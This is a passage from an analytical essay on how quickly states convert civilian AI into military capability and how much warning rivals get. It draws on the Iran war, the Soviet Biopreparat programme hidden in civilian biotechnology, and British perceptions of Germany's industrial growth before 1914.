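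Armed forces must also change how they work, and adoption figures can be a misleading measure of whether they have. The Pentagon had about 80,000 AI users in December 2025, according to DefenseScoop. GenAI.mil alone had 1.7 million by the end of August 2026, out of a workforce of about 3 million. But CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports that as of May, GenAI.mil's 1.3 million users had sent 57 million prompts, or about 44 each in five months. Most of the work is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. Changing who makes which decisions takes longer, and although AI can help train people, it can't make commanders accept less authority. The US Navy needed about fifteen years to integrate radio fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

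Finally, someone must authorise the system to act. A government can do this in a day, so AI can do little to speed it up. A government can also do it without outsiders noticing. In June 2026 the White House publicly told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, but a wartime order might stay secret.

China's public position is that human commanders keep the final decision. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from the official newspaper of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The number of articles stating that a human commander must make the final decision when forces use AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI also grew, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share making this point rose only from about 5 to 6 percent. Lim counted keywords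 and phrases, and treats the result as evidence of what the PLA endorses, not of what its officers believe.

The PLA is also running short of the experienced commanders it calls irreplaceable. After investigations announced in January 2026, only two members remained on the commission that runs the armed forces: Xi Jinping and a career disciplinary officer who has never led troops in the field. Lim argues that Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes machines will make up for them. If so, Xi might delegate more to AI than the newspaper admits. But an army without experienced commanders may be worse at testing AI and noticing its mistakes. The purges could therefore slow conversion even as they make Beijing more eager for it.

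### Why the gap may be wide

Ding and Dafoe chose electricity as their precedent because, like AI, it has uses almost everywhere. They argue that such technologies strengthen armed forces only after a long delay, through many small improvements and greater industrial output. Practical dynamos arrived in the 1870s, but electricity didn't transform American manufacturing until the 1920s. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888 and British warships carried wireless by 1900, but the navy's global network was still patchy in 1914, and Germany didn't fully equip its air force with radios until 1938. Ding and Dafoe think that if AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the deep learning advances of the early 2010s, its most important military effects could take until around the 2050s.

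One precedent is weak evidence for a forecast, and Ding and Dafoe grant that adoption may be speeding up. Electric motors required new wiring and rebuilt factories, while a language model can reach a million users in two months. But Ding and Dafoe don't count buying a single dynamo as adoption, and 44 prompts per person is perhaps comparable to that purchase.

Their theory is less reassuring about economic AI than the long timetable suggests. They find that armed forces gain most from such a technology when they can draw on a broad civilian industry that uses it. Britain had a strong electrical industry and excelled at military communications in the First World War. Russia depended on foreign suppliers for critical parts. At Tannenberg in 1914 its army had few telephones and little ability to encrypt messages, so the Germans learned its marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners. Russia came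 much closer to Britain in submarines, which required a narrower set of skills, so general backwardness can't fully explain the gap in communications. By this reasoning, a rival's AI engineers in hospitals and car factories would add more to its eventual military strength than any single weapon.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose work Ding and Dafoe discuss, stresses that adopting a military innovation takes money and organisational capital, roughly an institution's ability to change how it works. He also suggests that if commercial companies keep leading AI development, AI might spread quickly among armed forces and narrow the gap between the United States and China. Both could be true, since many armies may get good models but those able to reorganise around them would gain the most.

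Copying a rival's finished weapons is another shortcut, but it has become harder. Gilli and Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, observe that Imperial Germany could match the British battleship Dreadnought, while China has struggled to bring its jet fighters up to American standards. They attribute the difference to the enormous growth in the complexity of weapons. In War on the Rocks, they add that much of the necessary know-how is tacit, meaning that engineers learn it from experience and don't write it down. A thief who copies a model's weights, by contrast, has the whole model, but would still lack Maven's 179 data sources and the people who know when to distrust them.

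In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) doubt that AI can simply replace people in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, where judgement means choosing the best course given one's goals and values. AI makes prediction easier, which makes good data and judgement more valuable, and both may be scarce in war.

On the first day of the war on Iran, the bombing of a girls' school in the city of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military base, and a preliminary American assessment found that intelligence maps didn't show its conversion to civilian use, as Klare reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Officials blamed human error, and Klare considers it unclear whether AI contributed. Whether or not it did, a better model would not have updated the maps, and a faster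 one would have given officers less time to question them.

People who work in national security also see institutions as the main obstacle. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 of them for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 percent had worked for the US government or still did. Asked what would help or hinder the armed forces in adopting AI, they most often mentioned AI literacy and technical talent. Many described data that different systems can't share, and slow procurement came up in about a quarter of the answers on constraints. One respondent expected the military with "the highest learning rate" to outperform others even if its AI was slightly worse.

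These findings come from written answers that the researchers grouped into themes, so they are better evidence of common worries than of how long adoption takes. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligent AI, supported the survey. Its support probably matters more for the questions about catastrophe than for the complaints about procurement. Because the sample includes so many American officials, the survey is also a poor guide to how quickly China could convert its AI to military use.

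### Why it may be narrowing

Cyber operations skip most of the steps. An intelligence agency already has hackers, computers and authority to act, and it doesn't need a factory. If a new model is better at finding software flaws, the agency could use it almost at once. In the survey's optional cybersecurity section, which 42 people answered, 92 percent thought current AI agents could discover software vulnerabilities on their own, and 57 percent expected AI to favour attackers in the near term.

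Small drones shorten the production step because they use commercial parts from existing factories. Trade can also supply the combat data that a peacetime force lacks. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a July 2026 investigation by The Insider, Der Spiegel and Le Monde, which described a proposal to exchange Russian combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI capacity. Ukrainian intelligence believes that a Russian drone now in service has already benefited. A state that obtains such data can adapt its models to real jamming and targets without fighting, and the transfer will not appear in satellite imagery.

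Armed forces have also used general models for much more than paperwork. In the Iran campaign, Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to press reports summarised by The Decoder. Klare adds that the system could review damage reports after a strike and produce new target lists within minutes. An American official credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reported that, according to a senior Pentagon official, the armed forces also used xAI's model Grok in the strikes.

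The war sped up adoption. Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, and Mazol linked the growth to the Iran campaign. Estimates of adoption time based on peacetime habits may therefore be too long for a crisis.

A state may not need its own advanced model. In September 2026, CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* covered Anthropic's disclosure that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces. An attempt is far from a successful attack, but this one shows that a commercial service can help a government whose own AI industry is weak.

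### How much warning a rival gets

Warning time is the time left in the conversion when the rival notices it. It is useful only if it exceeds the time the rival needs to respond. Suppose conversion takes 24 months and the rival notices after nine. That leaves 15 months, which is plenty of time to harden networks but too little to build an air-defence system that takes 18 months.

The cases above suggest very different warning times for different kinds of force. The table gives rough judgements, since nobody has measured these intervals systematically.

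| Kind of force | What conversion still requires | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | A better model for hackers already at work | Little or none |
| Targeting and planning, with a platform in place | Security approval and connection of the new model | Months at most, with few outward signs |
| Targeting and planning, without a platform | Joining up data, exercises, new habits of command | Years, partly visible in budgets and exercises |
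| Small drones in large numbers | Combat data, parts, assembly and operators | Months, mainly from purchases and test flights |
| Missiles, warships and submarines | Specialised factories and test sites | Years, with clear physical signs |
| New weapons from AI-assisted research | Laboratory work, then prototypes | Little until physical tests begin, then perhaps years |

A rival that waits for visible signs could thus put off buying more ships and still do reasonably well against a naval build-up, but it would do badly against a cyber campaign unless it had hardened its networks in advance.

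China would probably also get more warning of an American project to put a model into military use than the United States would get of a similar Chinese one. Much of what outsiders know about Maven comes from American officials, budget documents and Palantir's demonstrations, all of which are open to China. The United States has to rely more on inference from Chinese military newspapers and procurement records.

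### A decisive advantage, or an option on one

The Iran war comes closest to testing whether AI-assisted forces can win outright. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day and killed Iran's supreme leader. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that by July the American commander in the region reported that his list of targets was "mostly exhausted". In late November Iran was still attacking American forces, and few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

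The United States did not gain a decisive advantage even over Iran, a much weaker state without nuclear weapons. Such an advantage would have left Iran unable to resist or deter its attackers. This is good evidence that faster targeting doesn't provide a decisive advantage by itself, but weaker evidence about future AI that might, for example, design new weapons or disable an enemy's networks all at once.

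A state can also lose its lead during conversion. Suppose one state's models are six months ahead of its rival's, but its armed forces take 24 months to put a new model to use. The rival gets an equivalent model at month six, takes 12 months to convert it, and fields it at month 18, six months before the leader. A six-month lead is realistic, going by the British estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking.

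For most kinds of force, then, a lead in general AI is like a financial option on military advantage. The leading state can pay to convert its lead into military capability later, but the option loses value if rivals catch up first. Cyber operations come closest to an exception because conversion takes so little time.

The lead can be dangerous to a rival even while it is only an option. The option becomes more valuable as conversion gets faster, which Drexler expects to happen. A rival that needs 18 months to respond could tolerate an option that takes three years to exercise, but not one that takes six months. It would have reason to act before the conversion time shrank that far, even if the leader had not yet converted any of its AI capability to military use.

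## How the Soviet Union hid a weapons programme in civilian biotechnology

In the early 1970s the Soviet Union began moving biological weapons work into an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. Western governments suspected a weapons programme for years, but they learned how large it was only after the director of one of its institutes defected in 1989. Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology in the same "dead zone" as AI, so the Soviet programme is probably the closest precedent for a state hiding military AI inside a civilian industry.

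### A civilian organisation with a military paymaster

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in April 1972, prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that Britain's draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspection, but that the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions. A laboratory could therefore keep working with anthrax and call it vaccine research, and foreign governments had no right to inspect it.

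According to Leitenberg, the Soviet Union decided at the end of 1971 to expand its biological weapons programme, months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes two government orders. A top-secret order in 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology and called for a new organisation, Biopreparat. A second order, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, and this civilian work, though real, also provided cover for the weapons programme.

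Some scientists may have supported the weapons programme mainly to get funding for their research. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership and campaigned for the programme, is quoted as saying that the party would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but several former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons work. If so, a spy who knew his private views might still have misjudged the programme's purpose.

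The Soviet government created Biopreparat in 1973. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) describes it as a network of some 40 research and production sites that officially reported to the civilian agency in charge of the microbiological industry. The Ministry of Defence funded it, and a lieutenant general headed it. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 sites in the whole weapons programme, including those of the defence, agriculture and health ministries. The two counts are hard to reconcile, perhaps because so many sites did both civilian and weapons work.

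Secrecy also kept staff from knowing about one another's work. Zilinskas writes that the programme was classified more highly than even nuclear weapons. Biopreparat's managers ran laboratories without learning how the armed forces meant to use the results. Few defectors could therefore describe more than the part of the programme they had seen.

### A plant built to wait

Stepnogorsk, in northern Kazakhstan, is the best-described of the production sites. Construction began in 1982 behind Progress, a civilian biotechnology plant that supplied the new site with electricity, heat and specialists. The weapons plant also did civilian work, developing vaccines, herbicides and medicines and giving Progress a better process for making ethanol. Its staff grew from 350 in 1984 to about 800 in 1991.

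The main building held ten 20-cubic-metre fermenters for growing bacteria. Centrifuges on a lower floor separated the bacteria from the liquid, and another building had equipment for drying and milling. Machines in underground bunkers could then fill small bombs. Western experts estimated that the plant could make 300 tonnes of weapons-grade anthrax in ten months if Moscow ordered it to mobilise for total war. It never ran at full capacity. Bozheyeva and colleagues say Biopreparat had six such reserve plants, while Leitenberg puts the number across the whole programme at seven or eight, or more.

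For most of its life, Stepnogorsk was a latent capability. If an inspector had asked what the big fermenters were producing, staff could have given a truthful, harmless answer. Other parts of the plant were harder to explain: the bunkers had concrete walls two metres thick, and one building contained a steel chamber of about 200 cubic metres for testing munitions on animals. From the outside, though, the bunkers looked like small grassy hills. The plant's military purpose would have been fairly clear to anyone walking round the site, but foreigners could not get in.

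### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

The strongest early clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a closed city in the Urals with a military biological facility called Compound 19. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects declassified American documents on what followed. The first public report appeared in October 1979, in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with links to Soviet émigrés. The CIA had also heard rumours from an émigré, but thought the evidence too weak to attribute the deaths to a weapons agent.

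American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring only after hearing the émigrés' stories months later. The analysts found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs of a visit by the Soviet defence minister. By early 1980 American intelligence was confident that spores had escaped from a weapons facility.

Moscow blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing opponent of biological weapons, to review the evidence, and he was not convinced by the American account. Because people kept dying for nearly two months, American analysts had thought that some victims inhaled spores and others later ate infected beef. Meselson saw no evidence of the intestinal disease that infected beef would cause, so he distrusted the sources, which were mostly second-hand. An American professor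 living in Sverdlovsk at the time had also noticed nothing unusual. Washington had earlier accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, but Meselson and other investigators found the charge unsubstantiated. In 1988 Meselson called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible".

Meselson changed his mind after he was able to visit Sverdlovsk. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in the region in 1979, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak, and Meselson led a team to the city that June. Autopsy slides showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) worked out where each victim had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the facility to the southern edge of the city, and livestock had died further along the same line.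 Rediscovered studies from the 1950s explained the late deaths by showing that inhaled spores can take weeks to make someone ill. The American analysts had been right that the facility leaked anthrax, but they were probably wrong to attribute the late deaths to beef.

Even this didn't settle what Compound 19 was for. The convention allows defensive research, which needs only small quantities of a germ. Meselson estimated that between a few milligrams and a gram had been released, while American weapons specialists argued for pounds. The Soviet scientist Kanatjan Alibekov, who later called himself Ken Alibek, said the facility was producing anthrax on an industrial scale. He told PBS Frontline that the leak began when workers forgot to replace a filter in the exhaust system.

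### What the defectors added

Kelly (2002) writes in *Verification Yearbook 2002* that by the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had an "impressive catalogue" of intelligence about a Soviet biological weapons programme. Their leaders did little with it. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Davis (2014) blames "Nuclear Blindness", by which he means Western officials' inability to see a threat in anything but nuclear weapons. Davis was a British intelligence analyst on biological weapons at the time and had reason to feel ignored, but Kelly gives a similar account of the delay.

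In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Davis helped question him. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says that, by his account, the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest.

Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published internal Soviet papers from those months. That January the foreign ministry had suggested telling the West a little more about Sverdlovsk. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict years of denials, and the diplomats backed down. The day after the protest, Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a letter about the programme that left out a good deal. Leitenberg finds that Gorbachev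 certainly knew of the illegal programme and repeatedly denied it to Western leaders, but also that military officers habitually lied to him. A rival who knew everything Gorbachev knew would therefore have learned that the programme existed, but might still have got its size wrong.

British and American experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, choosing them because Pasechnik knew them well. Months of negotiation over the terms had given the hosts time to clean up and rehearse cover stories. At Obolensk, they cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Pasechnik's old institute, they said the milling machines were for grinding salt. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but their superiors then contradicted them.

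Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, took part in these visits on the Soviet side. After he defected to the United States in 1992, he confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the inspectors. He also knew more about the organisation than Pasechnik did.

### Why the inspections failed

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Trilateral Agreement, in which Russia agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site. Teams visited four sites in 1993 and 1994. At three of them they found signs of a past weapons programme, such as large-scale production lines in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers and space for weapons-filling equipment. Kelly says the visits confirmed earlier intelligence but never produced a "smoking gun", because every site visited could also serve peaceful purposes. The Ministry of Defence's laboratories stayed closed to visits,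 and Leitenberg reported in 2014 that the three main ones were still closed.

Moscow had insisted on return visits. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured American sites once used by the weapons programme, saw derelict bunkers and filling lines, and claimed that the United States was keeping a capability in reserve. In 1994 the Russians asked to see two plants belonging to the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer feared for its trade secrets and agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the industry's anger over these few visits contributed to America's 2001 rejection of a draft system for verifying the convention.

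The visits still helped test what the defectors had said. Pasechnik had described particular rooms and machines, and the teams could check whether these existed and whether the hosts' explanations made sense. Without his account, the inspectors would have had far less reason to doubt the story about salt. Kelly concludes that information from "credible and knowledgeable defectors was crucial".

### The opposite error

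Soviet officials suspected the United States of similarly hiding a weapons programme in civilian research. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969. In 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that the government was handing over to cancer researchers, and he complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas reports that the KGB told Soviet weapons scientists the American programme was continuing. The usual story was that Washington had closed its military laboratories and passed the work to universities and private companies. He thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the programme had ended.

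The United States had encouraged the suspicion by using a double agent, until 1971, to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested that this deception may have led the Soviet Union to make more anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Leitenberg later took the view that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the convention.

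The United States made a more serious mistake in Sudan. On 20 August 1998, after al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory near Khartoum. Officials said that a soil sample from the site contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. They also said at first that they knew of no medicines made there. In fact the factory was one of Sudan's main suppliers of medicine, which officials could easily have confirmed with its customers. They gave more weight to the single soil sample, and the 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

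The mistake in Iraq began when an Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany, code-named Curveball, described trucks fitted out to make biological weapons. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, presented the claim to the United Nations in February 2003, although the CIA did not get to question Curveball until 2004. After the invasion, troops found two trailers carrying tanks and pipes. Iraqis said the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons, but in May 2003 the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency judged that they were for making biological weapons and that hydrogen would be a good cover story. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for banned weapons, concluded in 2004 that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made up his account.

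The explanation about salt in Leningrad was false, while the one about hydrogen in Iraq was true. Guilty and innocent governments both give innocent explanations, just as both build data centres, so such an explanation is weak evidence either way.

### Weighing an insider's word

An insider's testimony can have a high likelihood ratio, but how much a second insider adds depends on whether the two accounts are independent. Suppose a government starts with a 20 percent suspicion that a hidden programme exists. A defector then describes one, and analysts judge that such a person would be ten times as likely to turn up if the programme existed than if it did not. The suspicion rises to about 71 percent. A second defector who reached the same conclusion independently would raise it to about 96 percent. If he were only repeating what he had heard from the first, it should stay at 71 percent.

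Pasechnik and Alibek had worked in different posts, and inspectors could compare what they said with real buildings. Curveball's story had no such support before the war. When the trailers turned up, analysts who already believed him took them as confirmation, though the trailers would have puzzled anyone who had never heard of him. The better lesson from the Soviet case is that people's accounts and physical evidence were strong together, though neither would have been enough for long alone.

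The absence of defectors is weaker evidence against a hidden weapons programme than it seems. Biopreparat existed for 16 years before Pasechnik defected. If 1,000 people know what a programme is for, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of defecting in any year, the chance that nobody defects in 16 years is about 20 percent. If only 50 people know, it is about 92 percent.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

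A secret AI project may need a staff closer in size to Biopreparat's group of experts on deadly pathogens, which FAS estimates at 1,000 to 2,000 scientists, than to its whole workforce, which also included engineers, guards and animal keepers. A team of a few dozen could adapt an existing general-purpose model for military use. But AI engineers in many countries change employers often and talk to colleagues and journalists, which Soviet weapons scientists could not do. This difference shrinks as a government controls its AI workers more closely.

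AI converted to military use also leaves less physical evidence than a biological weapons programme. Soviet officials spent months preparing for the 1991 visits and still couldn't hide the test chambers. The owner of a data centre could delete a military version of a model, or move it elsewhere, before inspectors arrived. An accidental leak of model weights also wouldn't leave victims whose locations investigators could map, as the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk did.

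Commercial openness should make civilian AI easier to confirm than Soviet civilian biotechnology was. Foreigners could not buy from most Biopreparat institutes or compare the institutes' output with their sales. Today they can buy access to many AI models, test them, and ask a company's customers what they use its models for. These checks might prevent another mistake like al-Shifa by showing that a civilian business is real, but they would not expose another Biopreparat, which also did real civilian work.

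AI also changes faster than the Soviet weapons programme did. The Soviet Union began building Stepnogorsk in 1982, and scientists there developed their most potent anthrax agent in 1988. The first site visits came eight months after the diplomatic protest of May 1990, and the disputed plants changed little in that time. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in about two months. If an AI inspection took eight months to arrange, inspectors might examine a model that its owner no longer used.

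The law also differs. The Biological Weapons Convention banned offensive biological weapons altogether, so proof of any such programme would have shown bad faith, and Moscow had to hide all of it. No comparable treaty bans military AI, and governments announce much of their work on it themselves. An engineer who defected and revealed that his company worked for the armed forces might be reporting something already public. The government that received him would want to know how much those forces could do with the company's models and how soon, which he might be unable to say.

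## When industrial growth itself was read as a threat

Imperial Germany hid much less than the Soviet Union later did. It published its steel output and trade figures, and its parliament passed its naval plans into law. British officials could watch Germany grow, but they disagreed about what the growth meant.

The best-known attempt to settle the question came from Eyre Crowe, a Foreign Office clerk with a German mother and a German wife. His *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany* (Crowe 1907), a secret paper dated 1 January, offered two explanations of German policy. Germany might be deliberately seeking political dominance and naval supremacy, or it might merely be promoting its trade and culture wherever a peaceful chance arose, leaving open whether it would one day rule more of the world. Crowe doubted that anyone could choose between these with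 much certainty. He argued that Britain didn't have to, because the second policy could turn into the first at any stage, and a dominant position Germany reached without planning to would threaten other states as much as one it had won by conquest.

Crowe did test the first explanation, that Germany had a secret plan to destroy British power. A government with such a plan would have kept Britain friendly until its forces were ready, but Germany had been picking quarrels with Britain for twenty years, which Crowe saw as a flaw in the theory. The German navy didn't help him choose between the explanations (in Bayesian terms, he gave it a likelihood ratio close to 1), because he thought that under either one, Germany would be wise to build as large a fleet as it could afford.

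Crowe thought Britain could not accept German supremacy at sea, which would give one state both the strongest army and the strongest navy, but he did not see German growth as a threat in itself. He called the "mere existence and healthy activity of a powerful Germany" a blessing to the world. He thought Britain should not obstruct Germany in gaining trade, shipping or coaling stations, and that a weak Germany might leave France and Russia dominant. He didn't want to stop Germany from building a fleet either, and thought Britain should build two ships for every German one.

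Much of the memorandum is about Germany's conduct. Crowe saw the same pattern in Anglo-German disputes since 1884, in Africa, the Pacific and China: Germany made threats, Britain gave way, and new demands followed. He compared this to blackmail. Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as the Foreign Office's senior official, wrote a rebuttal. He thought many of Germany's actions looked less sinister in context, and that to foreigners the British Empire must resemble a giant with gouty fingers and toes stretched in every direction, screaming whenever anyone came near. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, called Crowe's paper "most valuable" and wanted the prime minister and four other ministers to read it. Some historians think Crowe had less influence on policy than his later fame suggests.

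### Steel and ships

German industrial output rose 5.4-fold between the early 1870s and 1910–13, compared with 2.2-fold in Britain and 6.7-fold in the United States, according to W. Arthur Lewis's index, reproduced in University of Toronto lecture notes. The steel and shipbuilding figures in the table below come from statistics that Lenin copied into his notebooks, now on the Marxists Internet Archive. The shares of world manufacturing come from the Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization*.

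| | Britain | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, 1886 (million tons) | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Steel, 1910 (million tons) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 26.5 |
| Share of world manufacturing, 1870 | 31.8% | 13.2% | 23.3% |
| Share of world manufacturing, 1913 | 14.0% | 15.7% | 35.8% |
| Ships built per year, 1898–1904 (tons) | 898,000 | 240,800 | – |
| Ships built, 1913 (tons) | 2,203,000 | 618,800 | – |

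Britain's share of world manufacturing fell by 17.8 percentage points, while Germany's rose by 2.5 and America's by 12.5. Anyone in London who feared industrial growth itself should therefore have feared the United States far more than Germany.

Germany's lead in steel didn't give it a lead in shipbuilding, either. By 1910 Germany was making more than twice as much steel as Britain. But British yards built 3.7 times as much tonnage as German yards around 1900, and still built 3.6 times as much in 1913.

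The battle fleet came from separate decisions. A law of 1900 set a target of 38 battleships, and the German government explained that such a fleet should make even the strongest naval power hesitate to attack. The editorial commentary in *Perceptions of German Foreign Policy in England* (Crowe 1907), an extract from the memorandum, traces the tension the memorandum describes to Germany's decision in 1897 to build the fleet. British naval spending rose from £31.25 million in 1907–08 to about £44.4 million in 1911–12, according to the Churchill Archives Centre's *Exercise 4*.

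Britain had also expanded its navy to counter much poorer states when they had large fleets. In 1889 it adopted the rule that its navy should match the next two largest combined, which then belonged to France and Russia. Each country had only about a third of Britain's industrial capacity in 1880, according to estimates in *Industry War and Power* (2017), a teaching handout.

Steel still mattered because it affected how long Germany could keep up. HMS Dreadnought, launched in 1906, cost £1.85 million, while HMS Queen Elizabeth, planned in 1912, cost £4 million. A poor state could not have kept building such ships for long. But the quarrel was about other things, and in 1911 The Spectator's *Topics of the Day* column blamed the bad relations on Germany's wish that Britain stop supporting France.

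### Germany's fear of Russia

Germany also worried about a growing neighbour. In July 1914 the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told his aide Kurt Riezler that the future belonged to Russia, which kept growing and weighed on Germany like a nightmare. The remark comes from Riezler's diary, and some historians suspect he later rewrote that month's entries.

German industry was growing faster than Russian industry. The estimates in *Industry War and Power* imply that Russia's industrial potential fell from 67 percent of Germany's in 1900 to 56 percent in 1913. The German general staff was alarmed instead by how Russia was spending its growing revenue. France lent Russia money on condition that it build railways towards the German frontier, and in 1914 Russia adopted a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40 percent by 1917.

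German war plans depended on defeating France while Russia was still assembling its troops. The new railway lines were expected to cut Russian mobilisation to about 18 days, only a few more than Germany needed. In the spring of 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight a preventive war first. Jagow recorded the conversation only after the war.

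Unlike growth in general, the railways and the army programme had completion dates, so Germany's leaders could estimate when it would be too late to respond. That gave them a reason to act before then.

### American steel and Japanese chips

By 1900 the United States was making twice as much steel as Britain and building a large navy. British journalists warned of an American invasion of their markets, much as they had complained about goods made in Germany. But the British government mostly gave way. It accepted arbitration over Venezuela's border after President Cleveland threatened in 1895 to impose a settlement. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to share control of a Central American canal, and by 1906 it had withdrawn its last garrisons from Canada. The Admiralty stopped counting the American navy among those it had to match.

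Britain's restraint is weaker evidence of trust than it looks, because even a government that sees a real danger may not take precautions if they would be ruinous. Canada was nearly impossible to defend, and Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, admitted in 1901 that the Americans could build a larger fleet than Britain's if they chose to pay for it.

American worry about Japan in the 1980s centered on semiconductors, a technology much closer to AI. Japanese companies overtook American ones in world chip sales in the middle of the decade. The US government pressed Japan into an agreement on the chip trade in 1986 and imposed 100 percent tariffs on some Japanese electronics a year later. The worry was military as well as commercial. Pentagon advisers warned that American weapons would come to depend on foreign chips, and in 1987 official objections led Fujitsu to drop its bid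 for the American chipmaker Fairchild.

Still, these officials feared depending on Japan, not being attacked by it. American troops and nuclear weapons protected Japan, which spent only about 1 percent of its output on defence. The United States had also encouraged the economic growth of Japan, its Cold War ally. The political scientist Michael Beckley and two colleagues examined this history in *America's Role in the Making of Japan's Economic Miracle* (2018).

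### What differed

The first three rows of this table use the handout's estimates of industrial potential. The last row compares whole economies at market exchange rates, so its percentages are only roughly comparable with the others.

| Observer and growing state | Growing state's size relative to the observer | What else the observer could see | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany, 1900–1913 | From 71% to 108% | Battle fleet across the North Sea, pressure on France | Naval race, closer ties with France and Russia |
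| Britain and the United States, 1900–1913 | From 128% to 234% | Growing fleet across an ocean, specific disputes | Concessions and withdrawal |
| Germany and Russia, 1900–1913 | From 67% to 56% | Larger army, railways to the frontier, alliance with France | Rearmament, talk of preventive war |
| United States and Japan, 1980–1990 | From about 40% to 50% | Small armed forces, American bases in Japan | Tariffs and limits on trade |

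Of the three states before 1914, the one that grew most relative to its observer caused the least military alarm, while Russia caused great alarm even as its industry fell further behind Germany's. Four cases are too few to show which other factor mattered most, especially since several usually changed together, but some explanations fit better than others.

Geography fits these cases well as an explanation, because a German fleet in its home ports lay about a day's steaming from the English coast, and Russia shared a long land border with Germany. Fleets alone fit less well, because Britain tolerated the American one.

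Type of government doesn't explain well which countries' growth seemed threatening to their rivals. A common language and elected governments probably helped Britain trust the United States, but Britain came close to war with republican France in 1898 and reached an understanding with tsarist Russia in 1907. An alliance clearly calmed American fears of Japan. But states also tend to ally with those they don't fear, so existing trust may partly explain the alliance.

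Specific disputes, such as a quarrel over a border, could help relations because they gave both governments something to settle. Crowe observed that Britain had more long-standing conflicts with France, Russia and the United States than with Germany, and the 1904 agreement with France consisted of settlements of such disputes. When British ministers asked the German ambassador what his government wanted, he answered in generalities, which left Britain with no defined demand to meet through concessions.

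### An index that counts growth as power

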